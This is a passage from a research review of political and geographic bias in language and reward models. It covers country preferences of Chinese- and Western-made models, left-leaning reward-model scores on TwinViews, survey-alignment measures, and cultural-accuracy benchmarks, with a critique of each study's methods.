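|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 | +0.84 |
| GLM 4 9B, Zhipu AI | −1.47 | −0.10 | −2.47 |
| Baichuan 2 7B, Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.37 |
| Yi 1.5 9B, 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.38 |

The three Western-made families, Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 4, moved away from China by 0.72 to 2.04. If these count as shifts towards the maker's side, six of the seven families moved that way, all except Yi.

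Qwen's preference for China was about as strong in routine disputes over trade or borders as in politically charged ones. It was much stronger against Japan (+4.39) and the United States (+4.34) than against Venezuela (+1.11) or Indonesia (+0.78). Among invented countries, Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest, so memorised facts about China can't be the whole explanation. Instructing Qwen to be neutral reduced the preference by about half.

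Changing the prompt language had less consistent effects. Chinese prompts moved five of the seven chat models towards China, which could easily be chance, and the base models moved in that direction too. The clearest case was Mistral, a French company's model, which disfavoured France in English (−1.46) and mildly favoured it in French (+0.45).

### How far the country results go

Seven families is a small sample. If each were equally likely to shift either way, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would happen one time in eight, which is the binomial p of 0.125 that Bladon and Bent report. A t-test that accounts for the size of each shift gives p = 0.032, but Qwen's shift is by far the largest. GLM is a doubtful case because its "base" model behaves as though it had already received some post-training. Bladon and Bent exclude it from their claim that base models are nearly neutral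 but count it among the six that shifted the same way. Without it, the split is five to one and the binomial p rises to about 0.22.

"The maker's side" is also an imprecise description. Mistral's English results favour neither China nor France. Of the four Chinese-made chat models, only Qwen clearly favours China, and its preference is smaller when it explains its answers. In that test, it mostly chose whichever country was listed second, so it picked China about half the time and showed a preference only in its confidence.

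A base model hasn't been trained to give verdicts, so a score near zero could mean that it has no preference or that it has one this question doesn't elicit. The problem is worst for Mistral, whose base model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of 0.04 percent. The Qwen base model almost always gave one of the permitted answers, which makes it a better comparison, though Bladon and Bent acknowledge that it too could have a hidden preference.

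An experiment also shows that pretraining text can change how a model treats a country, so country preferences don't have to come from post-training. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on Chinese state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese prompts about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. The experiment concentrated this text at the end of training, whereas it would normally be a small share of a vast web collection, so the result doesn't show how much such text affected any released model.

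The title *It's the Humans, Not the Data* claims more than the experiment can support. Turning a base model into a chat model involves example answers, preference labels, safety training and the selection of data for each, and AI companies rarely disclose enough to separate their effects. Much of that material is data, and language models write some of it. Law may also play a part. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, which a company could do even if no annotator preferred China. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* adds that a model's region of origin also affects its pretraining text and the languages it supports. None of the seven comparisons measured a reward model, so they can't show that preference labels caused the shift.

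### Partisan structure beneath neutral answers

A model can also represent a political distinction internally without expressing it. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 unfinished sentences, most of them about politics, history or science.

In earlier work, Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction in the chat model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. The 84 prompts' scores along this direction ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the base model and from −0.01 to 0.39 in the chat model, a range less than a quarter as wide.

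The generated text changed along with the scores. The base model completed "Medicare for All would" by predicting disaster for the American people, and called abortion access "a right, not a privilege". The chat model described the Medicare proposal neutrally and summarised arguments on both sides of the abortion debate.

Tam then split the internal activity into thousands of features and identified five with recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy. Some became active in the base model, but none did in the chat model on any of the 84 prompts. When Tam artificially strengthened two of these features, the base model wrote partisan text on political prompts, while the chat model's answers stayed balanced. Tam concludes that post-training disconnected the partisan structure from the output without removing it.

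"Disconnected" may be too strong. In the earlier work, pushing the chat model along the whole partisan direction produced partisan text, so some connection remains. The direction also came from the chat model alone, so the base model's scores aren't a reliable guide to left or right. The finding covers only one model, which Meta trained with example answers, rejection sampling and direct preference optimization, without reinforcement learning.

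*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in more models. Seven base models already had distinguishable internal representations of language about each of the five moral foundations, and post-training selectively rearranged this structure. However, a model can distinguish care from authority without favouring either one.

Neutral answers from the starting model are therefore only limited evidence that a reward model built from it will be neutral. A reward model copied from Llama 3.1's chat version would start with an internal distinction between Republican and Democratic text. If its preference labels leaned even slightly to one side, training on them could use that distinction to extend the lean to subjects the labels never covered. Tam didn't train a reward model, so this mechanism is plausible but not demonstrated.

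### Separating the stages of post-training

Researchers who train a model themselves can see which stage changes it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) classified models' answers to questions on subjects such as immigration as supportive, neutral or opposed. Of the training stages, fine-tuning on example answers had the largest effect. Fine-tuning a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning it on another dataset, Alpaca, instead raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points.

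Preference training on UltraFeedback or Anthropic's helpful-harmless data then changed these stances much less, with exceptions such as a 20-point rise in supportive answers about climate change in a run that used a reward model. Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets usually take similar stances and differ mainly in style. When they built pairs of answers that took opposite sides and always marked the supportive one as chosen, direct preference optimization raised support for immigration by 53 points. Ordinary preference data may therefore do little to create or correct a political skew.

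Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether further training could correct a political leaning in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to lean to different degrees toward Democrats' or Republicans' majority answers to survey questions, then trained them further on new mixtures. Training on an evenly balanced set of example answers brought every version to about the middle. Direct preference optimization on an equally balanced set left them close to where they had started, and the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to return to the middle. If fitting a separate reward model works the same way, balancing the annotators wouldn't be enough to remove a leaning the starting model already had.

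Preference training can still be decisive for some traits. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested the versions of OLMo 3.1 32B that the Allen Institute saved after each training stage. The model's preference for harmless options stayed flat through fine-tuning and jumped during preference training. A related OLMo model built for reasoning went through the same stages without the jump, but its preference pairs compared the quality of reasoning rather than chat answers. The content of the pairs therefore seems to matter more than the stage itself. The same method could show at which stage country preferences shift in a model that has such a shift.

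### Why both sources can be real

The two main findings don't contradict each other, because Christian and colleagues measured preferences for value words in reward models, while Bladon and Bent measured verdicts on countries in base and chat models. Pretraining could teach Llama to associate greatness with freedom, and Alibaba's post-training could still teach Qwen to side with China. Researchers have scored countries with one reward model, Starling (the section on geographic skew gives the ranking), but one model's ranking isn't enough to tell which stage produced it.

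The two sources can also combine. Christian and colleagues built their Qwen-based reward models from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5, a smaller model from the same family as the chat model that strongly favoured China in Bladon and Bent's test. If the smaller model shares that preference, those reward models started with it too, whatever the new preference pairs contained. A developer who found the skew might blame the annotators or the web text when it had come from another company's post-training. Telling these sources apart would require training reward models from several base and chat models on preference data from several countries, which a later section describes.

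## What tests of political skew have found

The most direct evidence of political skew in reward models is a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues, in which all three public reward models tested scored left-leaning statements higher on average than right-leaning ones. The study is small, its reward models are old, and nobody appears to have repeated it on newer ones. Yang compared reward models with survey answers and found the closest match with Southerners and people with little schooling, which seems to suggest a right-leaning skew.

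### Matched political statements

Fulay and colleagues named their set of 13,855 statement pairs TwinViews-13k. They prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the pairs in batches of 50, with a topic label for each pair. In one pair, one statement supports a legal right to paid family leave, and the other would leave the matter to employers.

Two of the researchers read random samples of the statements and found that every one they read took a political position. They also had a small language model, Gemma 2B, classify every statement as liberal or conservative. On average, it gave "liberal" a probability of 81 percent for the left-leaning statements, but gave "conservative" only 65 percent for the right-leaning ones. Some right-leaning statements express a conservative idea in language more typical of the left, such as a defence of school choice that uses the phrase "values and preferences" about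 parents.

The three public reward models came from OpenAssistant (about 0.4 billion parameters), RAFT (3 billion) and the makers of UltraFeedback (UltraRM, 13 billion). The larger models had a wider gap in favour of the left, relative to the spread of each model's scores. The models also differ in training data and method, so the comparison can't show that size is the cause. *Large Means Left*, a 2025 study of chat models, similarly found that larger models gave more left-leaning answers on a German voting-advice quiz.

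UltraRM was trained only partly on human preferences, because GPT-4 supplied the labels in UltraFeedback, one of its training datasets. Fulay and colleagues nonetheless describe all three models as trained on human preferences.

The statements also differ in tone. In a pair on clean energy, the left-leaning statement promises jobs and a sustainable future, while the right-leaning one warns of distorted markets and wasted taxpayer money. A pair on universal basic income has the same pattern. If a reward model scores hopeful sentences above complaints, part of the gap comes from tone rather than politics. The study doesn't test this for the three public models.

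### Reward models trained only on facts

Preference data mixes helpfulness, harmlessness, truthfulness and taste. To isolate truthfulness, Fulay and colleagues trained their own reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets:

- FEVER, the claims based on Wikipedia.
- SciQ, a set of science questions.
- TruthfulQA, which has questions that invite a false answer, such as what happens if you say "Bloody Mary" three times in front of a mirror.
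- About 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote for the study.

The reward models started from Pythia, a family of base models with public pretraining data, in sizes of 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Each combination of size and dataset was trained five times on different splits of the data. The training never used annotators' preferences between two chat answers.

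In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements still scored higher on average. This is weaker evidence than 12 independent results would provide, because all the models learned from the same pretraining text and were tested on the same statements. The larger models usually leaned further left. This comparison is a fairer test of the effect of size than comparing the three public models, although the researchers updated all the parameters of the smallest Pythia model and only a small set of added parameters in the other two.

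The result surprised them, and they checked two possible causes.

The researchers first looked for political content in the fact datasets. They searched for political keywords, read the flagged examples, and had GPT-3.5 classify 1,000 examples from each dataset as a second check. About 2 percent of TruthfulQA had some political content, as did less than 1 percent of each of the other datasets. SciQ had 35 examples about climate change, including a question whose correct answer is that human actions caused recent warming. The researchers removed what they found before training the models, so explicitly political examples are an unlikely cause of the lean.

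The researchers then tested whether wording could explain the political lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contain more words like "no" and "not", a reward model could score both lower for that reason. They trained a simple classifier that uses only sequences of up to three words. When trained on the facts from GPT-4 and Gemini, it leaned the same way as the Pythia models, so wording may well explain the result for those facts. On the other three datasets, its scores had no clear relation to the Pythia models' scores.

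This rules out less than it may seem to, because a classifier of this kind can learn that "incapable" is a sign of falsehood but, unlike a language model, can't connect that word with "undermine" or "illegal". Many of the falsehoods in FEVER are denials or restrictions, such as the claim that the sprinter Usain Bolt "is incapable of competing in sports". Several of the right-leaning statements, such as the one that marriage "should only be between a man and a woman", also forbid or restrict something. A Pythia model could have learned to give lower scores to denials and restrictions in general, but nobody has tested this.

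### Adding up the topic results

To compare topics, Fulay and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts a statement's score based on which reward model scored it, its topic, its political side, and the combination of topic and side. A positive coefficient means the conservative statement scores higher.

The published coefficients are easy to misread, because the figure for each topic is a departure from a baseline gap called the main effect. For the public reward models, the main effect is −0.516 and the figure for taxation is +0.641. The net gap on taxation is therefore

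−0.516 + 0.641 = +0.125

which favours the right. Immigration has a positive figure too, +0.167, but its net gap is −0.349, which favours the left. The table gives the net gaps for 11 of the 15 topics.

| Topic | Three public reward models | Pythia models trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.371 | −0.066 |
| Animal rights | −1.359 | −0.013 |
| Infrastructure | −1.082 | −0.037 |
| Renewable energy | −0.860 | −0.111 |
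| Labor unions | −0.669 | −0.232 |
| Healthcare | −0.544 | +0.017 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.538 | −0.124 |
| Death penalty | −0.483 | +0.151 |
| Education | −0.411 | +0.023 |
| Immigration | −0.349 | −0.101 |
| Taxation | +0.125 | +0.031 |

The public reward models lean left on 14 of the 15 topics. Taxation is the exception, but the regression's standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 0.12 on its net gap, so the gap could easily be zero. The fact-trained models lean left on 10 topics and right on five. Of those five, only the death penalty has a sizable gap.

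The gaps in the last column are also small. If the scores are taken at face value, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the left-leaning statement on climate change would win 80 of 100 comparisons under the public models and 52 under the fact-trained models. However, the columns can only be compared roughly because each reward model has its own scale. This also affects the public models' column, since the regression pools their scores, apparently without rescaling them, and so gives the most weight to the model with the widest range.

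### Where the lean could come from

Pretraining is the most likely source of the skew in the fact-trained models, because their later training contained almost no politics. Fine-tuning on facts trains a model to score statements by whatever internal features separate true ones from false ones. If the web text more often presented left-leaning claims in the style of reliable information and alongside it, those claims would share some of these features and score higher too. Ceron and colleagues found 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a 2025 study, found that base models already give mostly left-leaning policy recommendations, though more mildly than chat models. Christian and colleagues showed that a reward model keeps some of the values of the model it started from.

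The evidence linking Pythia's stances to those in its training data, the Pile, is weak. The two correlated at 0.66, which was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave so many unusable answers. Pythia 12B was the only model in that study with a slight tendency to support restrictive migration policy, whereas smaller Pythia models, after being trained on facts, scored left-leaning statements on immigration higher. Earlier work that Fulay and colleagues cite found that base models start further right and move left with fine-tuning.

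Hagendorff (2025) offers another explanation in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, arguing that a model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left. Honest answers follow the scientific consensus, which people on the far right more often reject on subjects such as climate change and vaccines. Developers define harmlessness in terms of harm and fairness, leaving out the loyalty, authority and sanctity that conservatives also value. Hagendorff cites the experiment by Fulay and colleagues as evidence that making models more truthful increases their left-leaning bias.

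The experiment doesn't quite show that. Fulay and colleagues didn't compare training on facts with training the same models towards another goal, and they leave open whether truthfulness produces more political bias than other objectives do. If agreement with science caused the lean, the fact-trained models should lean furthest left on climate change, but their gap there is close to the baseline, and their widest gap is on labor unions. Removing the climate questions from the training data may have narrowed the climate gap, however. Most of the statements are also about what a government should do, which facts alone can't settle. If harmlessness caused the lean, the public models should lean especially far left on LGBTQ+ rights, but their gap on that topic is about the same as the baseline and half the size of their gap on infrastructure.

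The test statements could also be at fault. GPT-3.5 was itself trained with RLHF, and may write more natural sentences for positions its output usually supports. Gemma's lower confidence about the right-leaning statements suggests that the two sides aren't equally well made, though it's unclear which way this would push the scores. The three-word classifier is some evidence against a simple difference in vocabulary. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge the risk of using generated text, but knew of no large set of matched political statements written by people. A few hundred pairs written by committed partisans of each side would do much to settle the question.

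Annotators' politics can't explain the lean of the fact-trained models, but could still contribute to the lean of the public ones. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) showed that bias in preference labels can reach a chat model, though they tested gender bias rather than political bias. They took labels on job recommendations and changed a growing share of them to favour gender stereotypes. The more labels they changed, the more often a chat model trained with the resulting reward model recommended stereotypically male jobs to men and female jobs to women. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not in the training data.

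Political bias in labels could presumably spread in the same way, if the labels contain it. They may contain little, since Bhatia and colleagues found that chosen and rejected answers in the common datasets usually take similar stances. Annotators could also create a lean without having any political preference. When Gaebler and colleagues raised only the reward for helpfulness, some of their chat models became more liberal. GPT-4 produced some of UltraRM's training labels, so its political leanings matter too. Chat models tend to score as liberal, and in the role-playing test *PoliticsBench* (2026), eight of them averaged 16.4 out of 20 on liberal traits and 9.3 on conservative ones.

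The fact-trained models also lean left, which makes it hard to attribute all of the lean to annotators, and pretraining looks like the most likely source of at least some of it. Researchers could test this further with little effort by training the same Pythia models to score falsehoods above facts. If the lean switched to the right, that would suggest the network associates truth with left-leaning statements. If it stayed on the left, the cause would more likely be something about the test statements that is unrelated to truth.

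### A wider audit of newer reward models

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) is the closest thing to a follow-up, but it did not test for left-right bias. It tested 27 reward models on stereotypes, safety and moral judgment, and examined five of the stronger ones closely. These five tended to score sentences that contradict a stereotype higher than sentences that express it when the subject was race or religion, but did the reverse for gender and professions. The two tendencies largely cancelled out in the overall average, so a biased reward model could look neutral.

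Averaging across topics could hide political skew. A reward model that leaned strongly left on climate change and equally strongly right on taxation would have an average left-right gap of about zero. An audit therefore needs to report each topic separately, as Fulay and colleagues did.

A high rank on the standard benchmark did not guarantee that a reward model avoided stereotypes. Across 24 reward models, those with better benchmark scores tended to avoid stereotypes about race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52), but not about gender (−0.37). It is unclear whether the newest reward models still have the political lean of the 2023 ones.

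### Comparing rewards with survey answers

Yang compared reward models with people's choices in two datasets, PRISM and OpinionQA. OpinionQA contains 493 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, with answers broken down into 60 groups by traits such as age, income, region and party. One question asks whether it will be good or bad for the country when most of its people belong to racial minorities. For each option, the reward model receives the question, the full list of options and that option as the answer.

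The exponential formula then turns the scores into shares, which Yang treats as the reward model's opinion distribution. For questions with ordered options, the match between this distribution and a group's answers is

alignment = average over questions of 1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of options and W is the Wasserstein distance. This distance is the average number of steps along the scale that one would have to move the answers to turn one distribution into the other. With four options, W is at most 3. An alignment of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means that the group and the reward model sit at opposite ends of the scale on every question. For PRISM, where the options have no order, Yang used a measure called the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores how far apart options are.

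The seven reward models were Beaver, LLM-Blender, Starling, UltraRM and three from OpenAssistant. Overall alignment with people varied mostly by model. On PRISM, alignment with all participants together ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for OpenAssistant's larger Pythia model.

The order of the groups was more stable. Yang ranked the 60 OpinionQA groups by how well each reward model matched them, then compared the rankings for every pair of models. The average rank correlation was 0.67. It was higher for income (0.91) and political party (0.83), similar for political ideology (0.69), and much lower for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30). A trait like party has only a few groups, so a high correlation is more likely to occur by chance.

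Yang reports that the models best matched people from the American South who had less formal education. The match was also relatively good for families with incomes under $30,000 and people who gave their party as "other", but relatively poor for people with more extreme political views. Adding a description of the respondent to the prompt, such as a region or party, did not reliably improve the match with that group.

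This result does not establish a conservative lean. Each group is defined by a single trait, so the result seems to combine separate findings about the South and about schooling. The South has many conservative White voters but also many Black Democrats. The survey covers science and personal relationships as well as politics, and the average weights every question equally.

### How both results can be true

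Only UltraRM appears in both studies, so some of the difference could come from the choice of reward models. The two methods can also give opposite impressions of the same model. In this invented example, a survey question is about a policy the left favours, and the reward model's scores fall steadily from strong support to strong opposition.

| | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Somewhat oppose | Strongly oppose |
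|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Reward model's share | 29% | 26% | 24% | 21% |
| Democrats | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Republicans | 20% | 25% | 25% | 30% |

The reward model scores support above opposition, so a test like TwinViews would find a lean to the left. Yang's measure instead gives a higher alignment with the Republicans (0.91) than with the Democrats (0.74), because the model's scores are so close together that its distribution is nearly flat, and the Republicans' answers happen to be nearly flat too.

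Multiplying all four scores by ten leaves their order unchanged, but the reward model's share for strong support rises to 64 percent. Its alignment becomes 0.97 with the Democrats and 0.62 with the Republicans. The measure therefore depends on how far apart a reward model scores the options as well as which option it puts first.

This could explain much of what Yang found. Reward models with fairly flat distributions would best match groups whose members disagree with one another, and would match committed liberals and committed conservatives badly, as Yang found for the more extreme groups. Different reward models would also rank the groups similarly, even if the models shared no political view. This is a guess, because Yang doesn't report how spread out each group's answers were, but the published survey data would be enough to check it.

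*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) measured how far six chat models' answers to Pew questions were from those of Democrats and Republicans. By this measure, the models leaned left on most of the politically important questions.

Results also depend on the form of the test. A TwinViews statement argues for a position in a full sentence, which has its own tone and vocabulary. A survey option may be only "A very good thing", which gives a reward model little to judge except its connection to the question. Yang varied the layout of one question in many ways and found no significant change in the order of the scores. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found reward models far more sensitive on a test of everyday moral judgment. One of them, INF-ORM-70B, chose the acceptable action in 39 percent of pairs with the usual prompt and in over 99 percent when the prompt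 spelled out the task.

Chat models have a similar problem. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 chat models a Swiss policy questionnaire, and their answers agreed most with left-wing parties. Nine leading models then voted on 48 real Swiss referendums. Their votes were centrist and varied with the language used. Two of the nine voted no on at least 83 percent of the proposals, both progressive and conservative.

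UltraRM's results are just as mixed. It favoured the left by the widest margin on TwinViews, yet in Yang's test of stereotypes it consistently scored the stereotyped sentence highest, whichever group the sentence was about. A reward model's lean on policy statements therefore does not reliably predict how it will treat other politically sensitive text.

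## What tests of geographic skew have found

A reward model can be "Western" in three ways. It can give higher scores to answers that favour Western countries, or to answers that express opinions common in those countries. It can also be worse at telling good answers from bad ones about non-Western cultures, which is a lack of accuracy rather than a skew. The evidence for the first comes almost entirely from one reward model. Researchers have tested more models for the other two, and the results show no clear divide between the West and the rest of the world.

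### Scores for naming a country

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) had the Starling reward model score answers that differed only in the country they named. They searched the Reddit forum r/AskReddit for phrases such as "best country" and "worst country" and found 957 questions. They kept 554 after removing duplicates, questions with a strictly factual answer and questions that a country's name couldn't answer. ChatGPT wrote one answer template for each question, such as one saying that a given country "has the best flag, in my opinion". The researchers then inserted the names of 181 countries and territories with more than 250,000 people into each template.

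They ranked the countries by score on each question, then averaged each country's ranks over all the questions. They reversed the order for the 231 questions on which being named is unflattering, such as "What's the worst country to live?", so a low average rank always means the scores favour the country.

Starling ranked the United States second, rating 179 of the 180 other countries (99.4 percent) more negatively. Ryan and colleagues compared the ranking with Gallup polls that asked about 1,000 American adults how favourably they viewed various countries. The rank correlation was 0.926 with the 2017 poll and 0.849 with the 2023 poll, where 1 would be an identical order. Britain, Canada, Japan and France came near the top for both Starling and the American public, and North Korea came last.

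The paper gives the number of countries in this comparison as 21 in one place and 19 in another. Its p-values match 21, so perhaps each poll covered 21 countries and 19 appeared in both.

The high correlation doesn't show that Starling learned American opinion in particular. Ryan and colleagues didn't compare the ranking with polls from other nations, and people in Brazil or South Korea might also put Canada near the top and North Korea at the bottom. Gallup also asks only about countries that Americans are likely to have heard of.

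The full list looks much less American. Morocco is first, Botswana fifth and Senegal seventh, and seven of the top 20 are in Africa. Switzerland comes just after Ghana, and Germany is 117th, behind Kenya and Jordan. Fifteen of the bottom 20 are also in Africa, so an average for the continent would hide how widely its countries' ranks vary.

The countries' average ranks are closer together than their places in the list suggest. A country whose name made no difference would have an average rank of 91. Britain, in 23rd place, averages 67.6, so it outscores about 63 percent of the other countries on a typical question. Canada (49th) averages 76.1 and India (80th) averages 84.4, so a small change in the questions could move a country many places. Such a change could also alter the paper's finding that 72.7 percent of the world's people live in the bottom 60 percent of countries. India is just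 inside that group, and if it had ranked about eight places higher, the figure would be about 55 percent.

Part of the ranking may reflect accuracy rather than skew. For example, Somalia is a more defensible answer than Denmark to the question of which country is the worst governed in the world. About a fifth of the questions concern quality of life, and another fifth concern tourism, where safety matters. Questions about flags or music are a better test of skew, but there are far fewer of them. Ryan and colleagues sorted the questions into 11 categories and made their data public, so someone could check whether the ranking holds for matters of taste alone.

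Human annotators can't have caused the ranking directly, because GPT-4 supplied the preference labels for Starling. It could come from GPT-4's judgments, from the language model that Starling started as, or from both. (The ranking also didn't carry over to the chat model trained with Starling, which the next section discusses.)

Tests of chat models give some indirect evidence of geographic skew in reward models. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that chat models associated Western industrialised countries with credibility and resilience, and much of Africa and parts of Asia with the opposite. The pattern differed when the task concerned breaches of international law. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues asked four chat models to choose between national accounts of historical disputes. GPT-4o mini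 chose the American account over the Chinese one 81 percent of the time.

Nobody appears to have repeated the country ranking on a newer reward model. Ghazaryan and Dönmez didn't rank countries in their 2026 audit, though they recommended that future evaluations cover diverse cultural contexts. The evidence that reward models favour Western countries therefore comes from one 2023 model, whose ranking fits that pattern only loosely.

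### Agreement with national opinion

Ryan and colleagues also tested how closely language models' answers match public opinion in different countries. They used 245 poll questions, all asked in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. For each question, they compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. They then subtracted each other country's similarity score from the American score, before and after post-training.

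The table shows the result for Llama 2, in percentage points. A positive number means the model was closer to American opinion than to the other country's.

| Compared with | Base model | Chat model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | +0.3 | +4.5 | +4.2 |
| China | +1.4 | +3.1 | +1.7 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | +3.5 | +6.0 |

The other preference-tuned models, Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr, also began closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion and ended closer to American opinion. Their closeness to American opinion relative to German and Australian opinion did not change significantly.

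The results for Germany and Australia might differ from the rest because opinion in those countries can be close to American opinion. For example, 16 percent of Americans called drinking alcohol morally unacceptable, as did 14 percent of Germans and 10 percent of Australians. In Nigeria 69 percent did, and in Jordan 86 percent. A model that moves towards American opinion on such a question also moves towards German and Australian opinion.

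These are chat models, so the shift could have come from any stage of post-training. Meta never released the version of Llama 2 Chat from before its preference training, so the stages can't be separated. A further test suggests that preference labels aren't necessary for the shift. Yi 6B, made by the Chinese company 01.AI, had been fine-tuned on example answers without any preference training, but it still moved away from Jordanian, Chinese and Nigerian opinion relative to American opinion. So a company's location doesn't reliably predict whose survey answers its model will match, even though most of the models in Bladon and Bent's test shifted towards their maker's side when judging disputes between countries.

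Oh and colleagues tested reward models before giving them any country-specific training. The first two columns of the table show how often each model correctly predicted which of two answers a PRISM participant preferred. Guessing would be right half the time. The last column shows how closely the OpenAssistant model's scores matched national survey answers, on a 100-point scale.

| Country | Choices, OpenAssistant | Choices, Tülu 3 | Survey match, OpenAssistant |
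|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 60.4% | 68.8% | 82.9 |
| Australia | 59.6% | 66.2% | 82.1 |
| Chile | 54.5% | 63.6% | 83.0 |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 63.4% | not tested |
| Israel | 63.0% | 62.7% | not tested |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 61.6% | not tested |
| Mexico | 51.6% | 51.6% | 84.0 |

Mexico has the closest survey match but the worst predictions. One possible reason is that flat scores do better on the survey measure, as in the earlier example of Democrats and Republicans.

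Both models were barely better than guessing at predicting Mexican participants' choices, but those choices weren't simply random. After training on other Mexicans' choices, the OpenAssistant model was right 60.9 percent of the time, though Tülu 3 reached only 52.2 percent. Both models predicted New Zealanders' choices less accurately than South Africans', which is hard to explain as a preference for the West. Small samples may explain some of these results. Oh and colleagues accepted countries with just over 20 participants and held back 15 percent of each country's participants for testing, so some figures may come from only three or four people. They also left out the United States and Britain, so we can't tell whether the models predict Americans' choices better than everyone else's.

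### Secular and self-expression values

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied style and values separately, so that differences in style would not be mistaken for differences in values. It matched 24 statements from the World Values Survey with questions that people had asked chatbots in the PRISM dataset, such as "Do you consider family important?" For each question, GPT-4o wrote two answers that leaned opposite ways on the survey statement without quoting it.

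GPT-4o then rewrote the answers in 16 styles, covering every combination of long or short, easy or hard to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold. Because both positions appear in every style, a model's tendency to score long answers higher would not favor either position when the researchers compare values. Human reviewers judged 98.6 percent of a sample of the material valid.

The test covered two trained reward models from the Skywork series and four chat models acting as judges (GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B). Given no information about the user, all six leaned towards the secular end of the Inglehart-Welzel map and, more moderately, towards self-expression. They favoured answers that gave little importance to God, national pride or respect for authority, and that put quality of life above economic and physical security. Their preferences differed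 on abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted.

On these questions, the models lean towards the secular and self-expression quarter of the map, where about 29 percent of the survey's 94,000 respondents fall. The opposite quarter, which combines traditional and survival values, has 41 percent.

This minority is only partly Western. Japan and China also score high on secular values, so a preference for answers that leave out God might suit a reader in Tokyo as well as one in Stockholm. Self-expression values are more distinctive of Western Europe and the English-speaking countries, but the preference for those values was weaker.

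Some of the preference could also come from how GPT-4o wrote the answers. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that the answer they counted as opposing a value was sometimes just more neutral, particularly on abortion. A model that favoured balanced answers would then seem to reject the value. The material covers only 24 questions and is all in English. Still, the same lean appeared in six models from several developers, and the survey behind Community Alignment found chat models' own answers in the same part of the map, so the lean is better supported than the country ranking.

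Developers could try to correct the lean by telling the reward model about the user. Ghate and colleagues tested this with profiles of about 200 statements on the user's values and four on preferred style. With the full profile, the best model chose the answer that suited the user about 75 percent of the time. With only the relevant statements, its accuracy was above 99 percent, but that figure is high by design because the researchers had kept only questions that GPT-4.1 answered perfectly under that condition. All six models did 1 to 2 percentage points better for users with secular values.

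When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, the models usually chose the style. The margin averaged 33 percentage points and was 47 points for one of the Skywork reward models. Yang found that describing a group in the prompt also did little to steer older reward models, so adding a line about the user's country is unlikely to remove a geographic skew.

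### Accuracy across ten cultures

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models can recognise a culturally appropriate answer. Its benchmark, CARB, has 8,576 prompts in ten languages, with each language standing for a culture. The prompts cover everyday knowledge, values, safety and language, including idioms. For each prompt, the reward model must pick the best of four answers, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

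The researchers made the good answers by giving strong language models reference material about the right culture, and the bad answers by giving them material about a different one. People then checked 200 sets for each culture and agreed more than 80 percent of the time.

Of the ten highest-scoring models, seven were chat models asked to judge the answers and three were trained reward models. The table averages each group's published scores separately because the groups have different strengths.

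| Language | Three trained reward models | Seven chat models |
|---|---|---|
| German | 77.1% | 82.0% |
| English | 76.1% | 69.6% |
| Japanese | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Korean | 73.5% | 75.1% |
| Chinese | 72.9% | 78.1% |
| Thai | 71.6% | 75.6% |
| Russian | 71.4% | 74.2% |
| Spanish | 69.0% | 71.6% |
| Vietnamese | 68.0% | 73.6% |
| Arabic | 67.0% | 67.8% |

Arabic scores lowest in both columns, but Spanish also scores low, and Japanese, Korean and Chinese score well. Across all the models tested, scores were generally higher and more consistent for languages with more text available. The results fit this pattern better than a division between Western and other cultures.

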